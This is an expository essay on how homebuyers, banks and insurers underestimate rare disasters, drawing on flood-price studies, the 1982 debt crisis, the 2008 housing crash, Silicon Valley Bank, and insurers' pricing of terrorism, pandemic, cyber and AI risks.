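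Bellaver and colleagues studied about 550,000 Italian home purchases between 2016 and 2024, separating damaged homes from undamaged ones. In May 2023, a flood in the Emilia-Romagna region displaced 45,000 people and caused about €10 billion of damage. Flooded homes lost about 10% of their value over the next nine months and then became more expensive than before, presumably because their owners had renovated them. In the same towns, homes that were at risk but stayed dry did not lose value.

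Yet Italian buyers did respond to a long history of floods. Across the country, homes at risk sold for about 1% less than other homes, and the discount was clear only in the regions that flood most often. It reached 3.5% in Emilia-Romagna and 4% in Tuscany. Young buyers got no discount, while more experienced buyers got one that grew with the frequency of floods in their region. (The young buyers in the data also had modest incomes, which could explain part of the difference.)

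The benchmark explains the Italian pattern better than the vividness of recent examples does. If vividness drove beliefs, the 2023 flood should have lowered the price of every at-risk house nearby. In a region with many past floods, one more adds little information, just as the eleventh disaster barely changed the estimate above. The 1996 hurricane in North Carolina came after 42 years without a major one, so a rational buyer would have learned much more from it.

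Even a stable discount may be too small. Bellaver and colleagues cite an American study by Hino and Burke that found discounts of 1.4% to 2.1%. Given what fair insurance would cost, an efficient market would have produced a discount of 4.7% to 10.6%.

### Forgetting or a short record

Gallagher tested whether rational learning could explain the rise and fall in flood insurance after a flood. He modeled homeowners who knew of every flood in their county since 1958 and used Bayes' rule to update their estimates of flood risk, then compared the changes in those estimates with real insurance figures. The model could not match both the size of the jump and the speed of the decline. It fit best when homeowners gave less weight to older floods.

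The table applies his method to the earlier example, in which 50 quiet years end in a disaster. One person weights every year equally, while the other gives each year 10% less weight than the year after it, a figure chosen only for illustration. Both keep their initial belief, equivalent to one disaster in 25 years.

| | Estimate with equal weights | Estimate with fading weights |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the disaster | 1.3% | 2.9% |
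| Just after it | 2.6% | 5.7% |
| 10 quiet years later | 2.3% | 3.9% |
| 20 quiet years later | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| 50 quiet years later | 1.6% | 2.9% |

After ten years, the person with equal weights keeps about three-quarters of the extra concern the disaster caused, and the forgetful person keeps about a third. The forgetful person's pattern looks much more like the insurance figures.

Before the disaster, the forgetful person was also the more worried of the two, because they had forgotten most of the quiet years as well. With these weights, even an endless record of quiet years counts for only ten, so the estimate can never fall below 2.9%. Forgetting therefore leads to neglect only in people whose initial belief is weak or has faded too, because they rely on what they remember. If floods come once in 25 years on average, someone who remembers only the last ten years has about a two-in-three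 chance of remembering none.

Concern about floods can fade in a community even if no one forgets them, because residents move away and newcomers replace them. Gallagher also tested a model in which people know only about floods that happened while they lived in the county, and 5.5% of residents arrive each year. In many versions of this model, he could no longer reject the hypothesis that people give older and recent experience equal weight. Other evidence on migration is mixed. After a flood, insurance fell back quickly in growing communities and stayed high in shrinking ones, as the model implies. But counties with many newcomers did not differ significantly from counties with few.

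The rise and fall in flood insurance shows that homeowners do not base their decisions on the whole flood record, but it does not prove that individuals forget. Having only a few years of personal experience could also explain why young Italians got no discount. The strongest sign that something besides learning is involved is that people cancel their insurance so soon, often while still living in the same house.

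Home buyers have more reason to rely on their own short experience of floods where information about the risk is harder to get. Italian law does not require sellers to disclose flood risk. In the United States, the government publishes flood maps, and buyers of homes in high-risk zones receive flood-zone documents with the purchase. Gallagher notes that ignoring the past can be rational if finding out about it is costly, but here the cost is small compared with the price of a house. American buyers who rely on their own few years of experience are neglecting information they could easily have used.

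### When the system has changed

Gallagher could call the fading weight given to past floods a mistake because he assumed that each community's chance of flooding stayed constant from 1958 to 2007. The federal insurance program and the army engineers who draw the flood maps made much the same assumption. If the chance is constant, records from 1960 and 2000 are equally useful for estimating next year's risk, whether or not there was a flood in those years.

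If the causes of floods change, older years should count for less in estimates of flood risk. For example, construction upstream can send more water toward a town that has been dry for decades. In the Dutch province of Limburg, the discount on flood-prone homes rose from 5.6% to 10.9% after the floods of 1993 and 1995, then vanished within 9 to 12 years. This was at about the time that a large flood-protection project took effect, so buyers may have correctly noticed that the river had become safer, rather than forgotten the floods.

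Protection can also make a quiet record misleading. The geographer Gilbert White pointed out that people build more houses behind a new levee, so a flood that gets past it does more damage than before, which is known as the levee effect. Quiet years are also weak evidence that the levee is strong, and an engineer could learn far more by inspecting it for a day. Suppose a sound levee has a 1% chance of failing each year and a weak one has a 2% chance. The sound levee has about a 90% chance of lasting ten years, and the weak one about 82%. Ten quiet years are therefore only about 1.1 times as likely with the sound levee as with the weak one.

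A change in the system should therefore make people less confident in a reassuring record. In the original example, 50 quiet years brought the estimate down from 4% to 1.3%. If the system then changes so much that those years no longer apply, the estimate should return to 4%, even though nothing bad has happened. Ten quiet years under the new conditions would lower it only to 2.9%. Someone who still believes the 1.3% estimate remembers the record correctly but is applying it to a system that no longer exists.

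## Did banks neglect the risk of a crash?

Banks lent heavily to developing countries in the 1970s. The last wave of sovereign defaults had come four decades earlier, and the world economy had changed so much since then that bankers could easily dismiss those defaults as irrelevant.

### Foreign lending before 1982

Foreign lending had a history of long calm periods followed by sudden, widespread defaults. Guttentag and Herring describe about 800 issues of foreign bonds sold in the United States in the 1920s. No major default occurred between 1920 and 1930, and only two issues had any interruption in payments. By 1937, 84% of the bonds issued in those years were at least partly in default. The borrowers all depended on the same world economy, so even 800 issues gave investors evidence from only one good decade.

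Between 1971 and 1980, Citibank lost an average of 0.29% on its foreign loans and 0.70% on its domestic ones, so foreign lending looked safer by 0.41 percentage points. Suppose a debt crisis would destroy 20% of the value of the foreign loans. If such a crisis had about a 2% chance of happening each year, the expected losses would cancel the whole advantage, yet a bank would have about an 82% chance of seeing no crisis in ten years. Citibank's record therefore could not show that foreign lending was safer.

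Foreign loans also carried a risk that domestic loans did not. A Mexican company could be profitable in pesos and still fail to repay a dollar loan if Mexico ran short of dollars. American law limited how much a bank could lend to any one borrower, but it generally treated borrowers in the same country as independent. In December 1982, four months after the debt crisis began, the exposures of nine leading American banks averaged 48.8% of their capital for Brazil and 45.2% for Mexico. Eight of the ten largest American banks had lent more than their equity to five troubled countries, and three of them had lent more than twice their equity.

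These figures show how vulnerable the banks were, but not what bankers believed. Edwards's estimates from interest rates come closer to measuring belief, but they are mixed. Besides the three countries whose implied probability of default fell, he studied Brazil, where it rose slightly, and Venezuela, where it rose significantly. If fear of default had simply faded with time, the implied probability should have fallen for all five countries.

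Bankers may have made a larger mistake by underestimating how likely the countries were to get into trouble together. Most loans had floating interest rates, which the banks reset every three to six months. This protected the banks when rates rose, but it raised every borrower's payments at the same time. If five countries each have a 5% chance of default and their troubles are unrelated, the chance that all five default is about one in three million. If a rise in interest rates would push all of them into default, the chance could be close to 5%. Guttentag and Herring think banks discounted this possibility.

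Bankers can also lend heavily to risky governments without forgetting the danger. In the fourteenth century, Edward III of England defaulted, ruining the three most important banks in Florence. The Medici remembered this, and in the fifteenth century they wrote strict bans on lending to sovereigns into the agreements that set up their subsidiaries. But they made exceptions, lent heavily to Edward IV and Charles the Bold, and suffered defaults that contributed to their bank's decline.

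### Why lenders thought they could leave in time

Many banks relied on short-term loans for protection. Citibank told its shareholders in 1981 that shorter maturities reduced the risk of lending to a country, because the bank could adjust its exposure as conditions changed. A banker who believes this has little reason to estimate the probability of a crisis years ahead, since he thinks he only has to notice trouble before his rivals do. This confidence is closer to optimism than to disaster myopia in the strict sense.

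The plan can work for one bank but not for all of them. Suppose a country owes $1 billion to each of ten banks, all due within six months, and holds $2 billion in foreign currency. Two banks can take their money and leave. The country would normally borrow again to repay the other eight, but new lenders will hesitate once they see banks leaving, so it cannot repay those eight on time.

Banks lent more as the crisis approached. Guttentag and Herring cite an International Monetary Fund report on the developing countries without oil that restructured their bank debt, or began to, between 1978 and late 1983. Bank lending to every one of them had grown very rapidly beforehand, and much of the growth came from new short-term loans. Some of the money financed capital flight by residents who had lost confidence in their governments and moved their savings abroad. The big international banks could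 have noticed this, because those residents were depositing the money with them.

Bankers who kept lending may still have understood the danger. A bank that is owed $1 billion may sensibly lend another $100 million if this prevents a default. However, this doesn't explain how the bank's exposure became so large in the first place.

One bank's plans suggest that its managers would have preferred to lend to different countries. In early 1982, a large Japanese bank gave Guttentag and Herring a list of the countries with its largest lending quotas: the United States, West Germany, Canada, Australia and Switzerland. Its largest actual exposures were to Mexico, Brazil, Italy, England and Canada. The bank lent where there was demand, and the countries that need foreign loans are mostly those that spend more abroad than they earn.

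### The house-price forecasts of 2005

Before the crisis of 2008, some analysts estimated the probability of the fall in house prices that later ruined their firms. Banks had bundled American subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with poor credit histories, into securities for investors. The securities' value depended on house prices, because a borrower who can't make the payments can sell the house and repay the loan as long as prices keep rising.

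In August 2005, analysts at the investment bank Lehman Brothers considered five possible paths for house prices:

| Scenario | Yearly change in house prices | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | +11% | 15% |
| Modestly aggressive | +8% | 15% |
| Base | slowing to +5% by the end of 2005 | 50% |
| Pessimistic | 0% for three years, then +5% | 15% |
| Meltdown | −5% for three years, then +5% | 5% |

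The analysts expected the mortgages to lose 11.1% of their value in the pessimistic scenario and 17.1% in the meltdown, as Econlib (2013) reports. House prices over the next three years were slightly worse than in the meltdown scenario, and a later estimate put the losses on similar mortgages at 17% to 22%. The analysts had understood well how much damage a fall in prices would do.

Lehman's 5% was not obviously unreasonable either, because a sensible person could have reached it from the national record. Analysts at another bank pointed out that national house prices had not fallen in any year since at least 1972. The learner from the flood example starts with a belief equivalent to one disaster in 25 years. After 33 years without a fall in house prices, that learner's estimate would drop to 1 in 58, or about 1.7% a year, which makes the chance of a fall within three years about 5%. A different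 initial belief would give a different answer.

The weakness of this calculation is that the housing market had changed. Prices had been rising at a record pace, and lenders had repeatedly loosened their standards. If these changes made the old record irrelevant, the learner's estimate should have returned to 4% a year, or roughly 11% over three years. Analysts could also have looked at regional prices, which fell by more than 20% in Massachusetts between 1988 and 1992. One bank's analysts objected at the time that national prices had often fallen after inflation.

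Banks more clearly failed to pay enough attention to the consequences of a crash. The Lehman analysts did not discuss what would follow from the meltdown scenario, although their own tables implied that even highly rated securities would lose their ratings. Economists who later read the research of five large banks found no report from 2005 or 2006 that set out the full chain of events. This looks like the threshold heuristic, although 5% is a high cut-off for an event that could destroy the firm.

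Lack of data is only a partial excuse. In June 2005, analysts at one bank declined to project losses for house price falls of more than 2.5% a year, because their data contained no meaningful declines. By December they were working through a scenario, devised by the rating agency Standard & Poor's, in which prices fell by 30% on the coasts and 10% inland. Standard & Poor's was optimistic because it underestimated the damage from such a fall, predicting losses of 5.8% and no harm to any of the safer securities. The bank's analysts expected more than twice those losses, but they were still optimistic about subprime mortgages because they thought such a fall very unlikely.

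An economist later showed that standard risk models, applied to data available by 2005, would have produced worst-case scenarios more severe than the actual fall in house prices. Either risk managers did not use their tools properly, or senior managers ignored the results.

### Risk models built on a calm decade

In August 2007, the chief financial officer of the investment bank Goldman Sachs said that his firm was seeing price moves of 25 standard deviations several days in a row. Haldane, the Bank of England's head of financial stability, pointed out in *Why Banks Failed the Stress Test* (2009) that if price changes followed the normal distribution, even a daily loss of 7.26 standard deviations would happen only about once in the age of the universe. The obvious explanation was that the banks' models were wrong.

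Haldane traced much of the error to the data. Banks had fitted their models to what he called the Golden Decade, roughly 1998 to 2007, when the British economy was unusually stable. Over the long run, output growth had varied about four times as much, and inflation about seven times as much. Regulators required banks to prepare for the kind of recession that happens once in 25 years. In the worst of the 25 years before 2007, output fell by 1.4%, but across the full record since 1857, the average fall in such a recession was 3.8%.

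Haldane considered a firm that sold insurance in mid-2007 against British share prices falling by more than half. If the firm had set its price using data from the Golden Decade instead of the record going back to 1700, it would have charged nearly 90% too little.

This comparison probably overstates the mistake, because the long record includes world wars and economies very different from that of 2007. Guttentag and Herring's distinction between risk and uncertainty implies that nobody could know how much of the older record still applied. But banks could have found a crash without going back to 1700, because share prices had collapsed in October 1987, within the working lives of many managers.

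Haldane also had evidence that some bankers chose mild tests deliberately. A few years before the crisis, officials asked a group of banks why they tested themselves only against modest shocks. One banker said nobody had an incentive to run severe tests. He said that in a severe shock the staff would lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs anyway, and the government would have to rescue the bank. The other bankers looked at their shoes. This is only one man's account of other people's motives, but he could evidently imagine a severe shock and its consequences.

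Cornand and Gimet (2011), in *The 2007-2008 financial crisis*, tried to test for disaster myopia using data on 7,360 banks in 151 countries from 2002 to 2009. They divided each bank's liquid assets by its liabilities other than short-term funding and treated a higher ratio as a sign of more risk-taking. The ratio rose from the mid-2000s until 2007 and then fell. They took this pattern as evidence of disaster myopia.

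The test is weak because it doesn't measure what bankers believed, and banks that saw the danger but expected a rescue could have behaved the same way. The ratio is also an odd measure of risk. Suppose two banks each have $50 billion of longer-term liabilities, and one holds $10 billion in liquid assets while the other holds $30 billion. The second bank is better prepared for a run, other things being equal, but its ratio is three times as high.

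### How good news can hide a risk

*Neglected Risks* (Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny, 2015) presents a model in which investors can neglect a risk even when it is fairly likely. They pay too much attention to whichever outcome has recently become more likely. After a run of good news, they think mainly about the boom continuing and multiply the odds of the other outcome by a factor δ between 0 and 1. If δ is 1, they are fully rational, and if it is 0, they ignore the other outcome completely.

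Suppose investors start with a 20% probability of a crash, which counts as much as a single piece of news, and δ is 0.1. The table shows what happens as news arrives:

| News so far | Rational probability of a crash | Investors' probability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 good | 5% | 0.5% |
| 3 good, then 25 good and 1 bad | 4% | 0.4% |
| 3 good, then 10 good and 1 bad | 8% | 47% |

In the second row, the bad news comes with so much good news that the rational probability of a crash still falls, and investors treat the bad news as an aberration. In the third row, the rational probability rises from 5% to 8%. Because a crash has become more likely, investors discount the odds of a boom instead, and their estimate of the probability of a crash jumps from almost zero to nearly one half.

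Markets behaved somewhat like this in 2007 and 2008. Gennaioli and colleagues note that investors stayed calm when the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed and panicked only after Lehman failed. Analysts' reports on house prices showed a similar pattern. In monthly updates from December 2006 to March 2007, one bank's analysts reported signs of stabilization, and in September 2007 they thought prices were near the bottom. By May 2008 they expected prices to fall another 15% within a year.

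In Guttentag and Herring's account, the availability heuristic makes fear fade simply because time passes. But in Gennaioli and colleagues' model, investors misjudge the risk only when news has changed the probabilities, so a long period without informative news would create no bias. The model therefore applies better to a boom than to an uneventful period. It doesn't show that bankers think this way, since Gennaioli and colleagues designed it to explain patterns they already knew about.

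Bank share prices provide a more direct test. If shareholders know that a credit boom has made bank shares riskier, they should pay less for them and earn a higher average return as compensation. Matthew Baron and Wei Xiong studied a long record from many countries and found that after bank credit had grown rapidly, bank shares were more likely to crash, yet their average returns were lower. Expected government rescues cannot easily explain this, because investors who correctly foresaw rescues would still have demanded a fair return. But the result concerns shareholders, and bank managers may have known more than they did.

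### What bankers did with their own money

A banker who privately expects a crash may still take risks at work because the firm pays him to, but he has much less reason to take them when buying his own home. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, therefore used home purchases and sales to study what people in the mortgage business believed. They took the names of mid-level managers in securitization, the business of turning loans into securities, from the attendance list of the industry's largest conference in 2006. They then used public records to find out when these managers had bought and sold their homes.

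If the managers had foreseen the crash, some should have sold their homes before 2007, or at least avoided buying more property between 2004 and 2006. Cheng and colleagues compared them with financial analysts who covered large companies outside homebuilding and with lawyers who did not specialize in real estate. Neither group had special knowledge of housing. The analysts were a useful comparison because they worked for similar firms and probably also received large bonuses in the boom.

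The securitization managers showed no sign of foresight. During the boom they bought second homes and moved into more expensive houses, especially in Southern California, where the bubble was larger than in New York. Their homes performed significantly worse as investments than those of the other two groups. Managers whose firms did badly in the crisis did particularly poorly. They also sold many of their recently bought homes between 2007 and 2009, which suggests they had expected their high incomes to last.

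This is strong evidence against the theory that Wall Street knew a housing crash was coming and sold the mortgages anyway. It is weaker evidence of how likely the managers thought a crash was, since someone who put the chance at 5% might still have bought a beach house. The managers were not subprime borrowers, so their own housing decisions also reveal little about how they judged subprime loans. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that some managers might have protected themselves in ways that property records do not show, such as betting against the shares of housing companies.

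The study also cannot fully separate belief from incentive. People who earn their living from mortgages have a motive to believe that mortgages are safe, and may act on that belief when they buy their own homes. In that case, the managers' belief would have been sincere, but their incentives would have caused it.

Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2009), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, found that bank chief executives did not reduce their holdings of their own banks' shares before or during the crisis. They found no sign that the executives had hedged against a fall, and the executives lost large sums. Banks whose chief executives' interests were more closely aligned with shareholders' did no better than others, and possibly did worse. If bad incentives had been the main problem, those banks should have done better.

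*Bank Executive Compensation And Capital Requirements Reform* argues the opposite, that pay encouraged executives to take excessive risks at the expense of long-term shareholders. In it, Sanjai Bhagat and Brian Bolton studied 14 of the largest American financial institutions between 2000 and 2008. According to Maclean's, they found that executives were 30 times more likely to sell their firms' shares than to buy them, and that the chief executives' earnings exceeded their 2008 losses on shares by $649 million.

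The two findings are compatible. Imagine a chief executive who holds $100 million of shares. Each year for eight years, the bank gives her another $10 million of shares and she sells the same amount. If the share price stays constant, she still holds $100 million of shares at the end and has collected $80 million in cash. If the shares then fall by 80%, she loses $80 million, but her remaining shares and the cash together are worth the $100 million she started with.

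Executives who receive much of their pay in shares will usually sell more than they buy, so frequent selling does not show that they expected a crash. Keeping a large holding does not prove confidence either, because a chief executive who sold most of her shares would alarm investors, and she may have agreed to keep a minimum number. The size of the losses makes it unlikely that many chief executives foresaw how bad the crisis would be, but they could have known that their banks were taking large risks and considered the pay worth it.

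### Whether a crisis leaves a lasting mark

Banks can remain too cautious for years after a crisis. *Expectations and Credit Slumps* (Falato and Xiao, 2022) uses a Federal Reserve survey in which large banks report each year whether they expect more or fewer of their loans to go bad. It compares their answers from 2005 to 2020 with what happened to the loans. A bank that was too pessimistic one year tended to remain so for the next two, and large banks corrected themselves more slowly than small ones.

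These mistakes affected lending. In the decade after the crisis, banks that had recently been too pessimistic lent less, even after Falato and Xiao allowed for weak demand, tighter capital rules and how badly each bank's loans had performed in the crisis. This fits the prediction that people are too fearful after a shock. But banks answered the survey about the coming year on the assumption that the economy would develop as forecasters expected, so their answers cannot show how likely they thought another crash was, or whether their caution would last through thirty years without a crash.

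Banks seem to have learned much less when the disaster happened to someone else. In the early 1980s, the largest American banks depended heavily on short-term funding that lenders could withdraw at any sign of trouble. Several banks that relied on it had already run into difficulty, and the debt crisis of 1982 had made lenders nervous. Yet between 1981 and 1984 the largest banks reduced their dependence on this funding by less than a tenth, while smaller banks, which had depended on it much less, cut theirs by about a third. Guttentag and Herring argue that the response was weak because no failure had set off a wave of runs on other banks.

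The danger became obvious in May 1984. Continental Illinois, a large Chicago bank, had financed more than four-fifths of its long-term assets with funds of this kind. A rumor that it was about to go bankrupt set off a run, and within nine days the authorities had to guarantee all its debts. An investigation found that 66 other banks had each lent Continental more than their own capital.

In 1986, partly to answer the charge of hindsight, Guttentag and Herring warned that banks were becoming more exposed to a shock that had not yet happened, a loss of confidence that spreads from one major bank to others. Such a panic followed Lehman's failure 22 years later. Their warning was hard to prove wrong because it gave no date, but they correctly identified a weakness that banks were still tolerating.

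### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, failed in March 2023, less than fifteen years after Lehman. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds while interest rates were very low. When the Federal Reserve raised rates from near zero to more than 4% within a year, the bonds lost much of their value. Depositors learned of the losses and rushed to withdraw their money.

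In *Bankers suffer from 'disaster myopia'; regulators shouldn't ignore it*, Thomas, a former student of Guttentag, presents the failure as a clear case of disaster myopia. He notes that interest rates had been low for over twenty years, and that the bank's chief executive told Congress he had expected them to stay low because the Federal Reserve's chairman had called inflation "transitory."

The quiet period was shorter than that, since the Federal Reserve's main rate was above 5% as recently as 2007. Rising interest rates are also fairly ordinary, and banks have standard ways to protect themselves against them. Many American savings institutions failed in the 1980s after making the same mistake. The bank's managers did not need to imagine anything unprecedented, so their failure looks more like poor risk management than a misjudgment of a rare shock.

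The Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure makes it even less likely that the bank simply forgot the risk. It found that the bank had removed its protection against rising interest rates to support short-term profits. When the bank's models showed too much risk, managers discounted the warning by changing the assumptions, which lowered the measured risk but left much of the real risk in place.

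Supervisors were also slow to act. Thomas notes that the Federal Reserve approved Silicon Valley Bank's purchase of a competitor in June 2021 and called its risk management acceptable. He contrasts this with JPMorgan Chase, which bought the failing First Republic Bank in 2023 and said it had hedged the interest-rate risk within two days. The comparison is a little unfair, because a hedge bought after rates have risen only prevents further losses, and by early 2023 Silicon Valley Bank had already taken most of the losses on its bonds. The remaining danger was a sudden run by depositors, which is much rarer than a rise in interest rates and much closer to what Guttentag and Herring meant by a shock.

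## Do insurers misjudge rare losses too?

Insurers ought to judge rare losses better than banks do, because pricing such losses is their business. They employ actuaries to estimate what claims will cost and have records from thousands of customers. If insurers also neglect rare losses, a lack of expertise cannot fully explain why firms do so.

### Hurricanes before and after Andrew

In August 1992, Hurricane Andrew struck south Florida and cost insurers about $15.5 billion. Insurers had always known about hurricanes and charged for wind damage, but they generally based the charge on their own claims from the previous few decades, and the area had not had a major hurricane since 1965. Like Citibank's record on foreign loans, those claims came from a quiet period and were a poor guide to the cost of a rare, large loss. Many more people had also moved to the coast. A 1986 industry study had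 examined how insurers would cope with two $7 billion hurricanes in one year, and Andrew alone cost about as much as both.

Several insurers failed after Hurricane Andrew. Others raised their prices or tried to leave Florida, and the state set up a fund to share the cost of future hurricanes. Insurers also turned to computer models, which simulate thousands of possible storms and estimate the damage to current buildings.

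Insurers that used the models could still be surprised. Seven major hurricanes hit the United States in 2004 and 2005, and Katrina alone cost private insurers $48 billion. Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011) note in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?* that some insurers and modeling firms then revised their models to allow for greater climate-related risk. No major hurricane struck the mainland again until 2017. Two bad years were weak evidence for the revision, although the long gap that followed doesn't prove it wrong.

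### Terrorism and pandemics

Before September 11, 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in standard commercial policies at no extra cost. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* notes that earlier attacks, some costing hundreds of millions of dollars, had hardly changed this. Insurers in London had already received a stronger warning. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026), a paper for the think tank CSIS, recounts how IRA bombs in 1992 and 1993 drove reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, out of the British terrorism market. The British government then helped set up a pool to replace them.

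The attacks of September 11 cost insurers $32.5 billion. Many insurers then excluded terrorism or charged far more to cover it. Chicago's O'Hare Airport had to pay over 275 times as much as before for each dollar of cover.

Ordinary learning cannot easily explain such an increase. In the flood example, the learner started as if they had already seen one disaster, so the next one roughly doubled their estimate. For one disaster to multiply the estimate by 275, the learner would have to start as if they had seen about 0.004 disasters, which is close to never having considered the possibility. But prices also depend on how much capital insurers have, and insurers had just paid out a great deal of it. They also raised prices for cover unrelated to terrorism.

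In 2002, Congress agreed to bear part of the cost of any future catastrophic terrorist attack. It meant the program to be temporary, but BENS's *A Public Private Partnership Approach to a Federal Cyber Insurance Backstop* reports four renewals, the most recent until 2027. Specialist firms now sell terrorism risk models, which underwriters consider very uncertain but better than nothing.

Life insurers came through COVID-19 fairly well. They model epidemics explicitly, and European rules require them to hold capital against one. Insurers that sold business-interruption cover, which replaces a firm's income when it has to close, lost heavily. They had not foreseen long lockdowns, and many had not charged for pandemic risk because they believed their policies excluded it. Courts ruled against some of these insurers.

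At least part of the property insurance industry had considered the danger. In 2006, after the SARS outbreak, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard American policies, wrote an exclusion for losses caused by viruses. Explicit exclusions for infectious disease became much more common after 2020.

### Cyberattacks

Ordinary business policies originally didn't mention hacking, so insurers could owe money for attacks whose risk they had never priced. Specialist cyber insurance appeared in the late 1990s, with narrow terms and low limits, and ISO gradually removed digital losses from its standard policies. Several large data breaches between 2013 and 2017 gave insurers a record of losses to work from.

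The 2017 NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion. Yet cyber insurers' claims that year came to 32.4% of their premiums, below the 40% to 60% they usually aim for. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, whose author works for a company that insures AI, treats this as evidence that insurers price catastrophic cyber risk fairly well.

Cyber insurers' record is weaker evidence than it seems that they charge enough for rare losses. The drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion for the NotPetya cyberattack under its property policies, so that loss did not count against cyber insurance. NotPetya was also far smaller than the worst attack that insurers fear. One estimate is that an insured cyber loss of at least $30 billion will occur in the United States about once in 250 years. The chance of ten years without one is about 96%, so insurers would probably look successful for a decade whether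 or not they had charged enough to cover it.

Graham Steele, then a US Treasury official, said in *Remarks by Assistant Secretary Graham Steele* that cyber models could give widely different results for extreme scenarios, and that insurers had responded with tighter wording and broader exclusions. Insurers have therefore become more confident about ordinary breaches while trying to avoid catastrophic ones. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) told the Treasury that the market was unlikely to solve the problem of simultaneous losses by itself.

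### What underwriters charge for ambiguity

In these cases, insurers often charged too little before a disaster. Surveys of insurance professionals suggest the opposite. For *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* (1993), Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros asked underwriters, who decide whether to offer cover and at what price, about several hypothetical risks. Each had a 1% chance of causing a $1 million loss, so the expected loss was $10,000. In some versions, all experts agreed on the 1%, while in others it was only the best estimate and experts disagreed widely. The size of the loss was also certain in some versions and uncertain in others.

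The table converts the underwriters' average answers into premiums:

| Risk | Both known | Probability ambiguous | Size of loss uncertain | Both unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed peril | $15,900 | $24,400 | $17,900 | $27,000 |
| Earthquake | $19,600 | $23,300 | $23,800 | $29,400 |
| Leaking underground tank | $17,500 | $27,000 | $24,400 | $32,300 |

When underwriters knew the size of a loss but its probability was ambiguous, they set premiums 19% to 54% higher than when both were known. The policies were hypothetical, and fewer than one in five of the underwriters surveyed replied.

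Actuaries reacted more strongly to ambiguity in *Pricing Insurance and Warranties* (Hogarth and Kunreuther, 1992). They priced a warranty covering a possible $100 repair to each of 100,000 computers. In one version, a defect would affect either every computer or none. The median actuary charged about $1.22 per computer when the probability was known to be 1%, but about $11 when it was ambiguous. At most 22 actuaries answered each version, so the exact figures are unreliable.

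That difference apparently reflects the actuaries' dislike of ambiguity, since a general dislike of risk cannot explain it. Suppose two equally credible experts put the probability of the defect at 0.5% and 1.5%. The insurer's overall probability is 1%, just as it would be if both experts said 1%, and the same two outcomes are possible. Even a very risk-averse insurer should therefore charge the same price in both cases.

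Cabantous and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 80 American insurance professionals in 2008. On average, the professionals charged 25% to 30% more when both experts gave a range of 0.5% to 2%, or when one said 0.5% and the other 2%, than when both said 1%. Averaging could account for most of this increase, because the midpoint of 0.5% and 2% is 1.25%, which would justify charging 25% more without any dislike of ambiguity. But the median premium rose by at least 50%, more than averaging can explain.

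Kunreuther and colleagues also interviewed reinsurers and found that their response depended on the kind of ambiguity. If experts disagreed or the risk was unfamiliar, reinsurers would probably offer cover at a higher price. If they suspected they were missing an important fact, they tended to refuse cover at any price. A customer who knows that fact may be buying insurance because of it.

### The winner's curse

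Charging more for ambiguous risks may protect insurers from the winner's curse, the tendency for the winner of an auction to be the bidder who made the biggest mistake. In insurance, the lowest price usually wins, so the business goes to the insurer that most underestimates the risk.

This example adapts an auction from *Winner's Curse* (2009), a report by the GIRO Working Party, a group of actuaries. Three insurers bid to cover a risk with a true expected cost of $100, and the lowest bid wins. Each is equally likely to estimate the cost at $90, $100 or $110, and bids its estimate. The estimates are right on average, but the chance that at least one insurer bids $90 is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%. The average winning bid is about $93, so the winner loses about $7 on average.

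More competition makes the problem worse. With five insurers, the average winning bid falls to about $91. More uncertainty lowers bids even more. If the three insurers' estimates range from $80 to $120 in steps of $10, the average winning bid is $88, and all the insurers would have to add $12 to their bids to break even, compared with $7 in the original example.

The surveys found a surcharge that grows with uncertainty. Hogarth and Kunreuther credit this explanation to Mumpower's *Risk, Ambiguity, Insurance, and the Winner's Curse* (1991). Underwriters could learn to add the surcharge without knowing the theory, because insurers that don't add one win the policies they have underpriced and lose money on them.

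The surveys do not show that the habit arose this way. Underwriters may also fear being blamed if an unusual risk ruins the firm, and actuaries have to justify their prices to underwriters. Researchers could test the explanation better by telling insurers how many competitors they faced and seeing whether the surcharge grew with the number.

*Price Cutting in Liability Insurance Markets* (Harrington and Danzon, 1994) found that price-cutting in American liability insurance was consistent with firms taking excessive risks because they had little to lose from insolvency, but not with firms being misled by poor information. It also found large forecasting errors across the whole industry. A surcharge based on how much experts disagree offers little protection against a mistake they all make.

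### Named and unnamed risks

Underwriters can add a surcharge for ambiguity only after somebody has identified the risk. This suggests that insurers often cover unidentified risks without charging for them, and overprice or exclude risks that they have identified but cannot measure.

Terrorism fits this pattern well, since cover cost nothing before 2001 and was expensive or unavailable afterward. Pandemics also fit, because life insurers had named the risk and charged for it, while many property insurers did not charge for it. Cyber insurance fits roughly. Hurricanes do not fit, because insurers had named the risk but still charged too little for it. Of the four cases, Hurricane Andrew is the closest to disaster myopia in the strict sense, although insurers' reliance on a short record could have caused the error without the availability heuristic.

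The claim that insurers overprice named risks is harder to establish. A 1981 study found that premiums for nuclear plants implied a serious accident about once in 400 reactor-years, while a government report had estimated one in 20,000. By that estimate, insurers were charging fifty times too much, but a 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate.

Earthquake insurance also shows that a high price can look excessive throughout a quiet period and still be too low. In 1993, Kunreuther and colleagues noted that the business had been profitable so far. A year later, the Northridge earthquake cost insurers far more than they had collected in earthquake premiums over the previous two decades.

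The choice of examples is also a problem, because these cases are well known for ending in large losses. Insurers presumably cover many other unnamed risks that never cause trouble, and looking for them all would be expensive.

### AI exclusions

Until recently, most business policies did not mention AI, so insurers covered losses involving it by default. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares this "silent AI" with earlier policies that did not mention hacking. In January 2026, ISO introduced optional exclusions for generative AI, whose definition includes any machine-learning system that can create text, images or code. The widest exclusion removes injury and damage "arising out of" such systems from a company's general liability policy.

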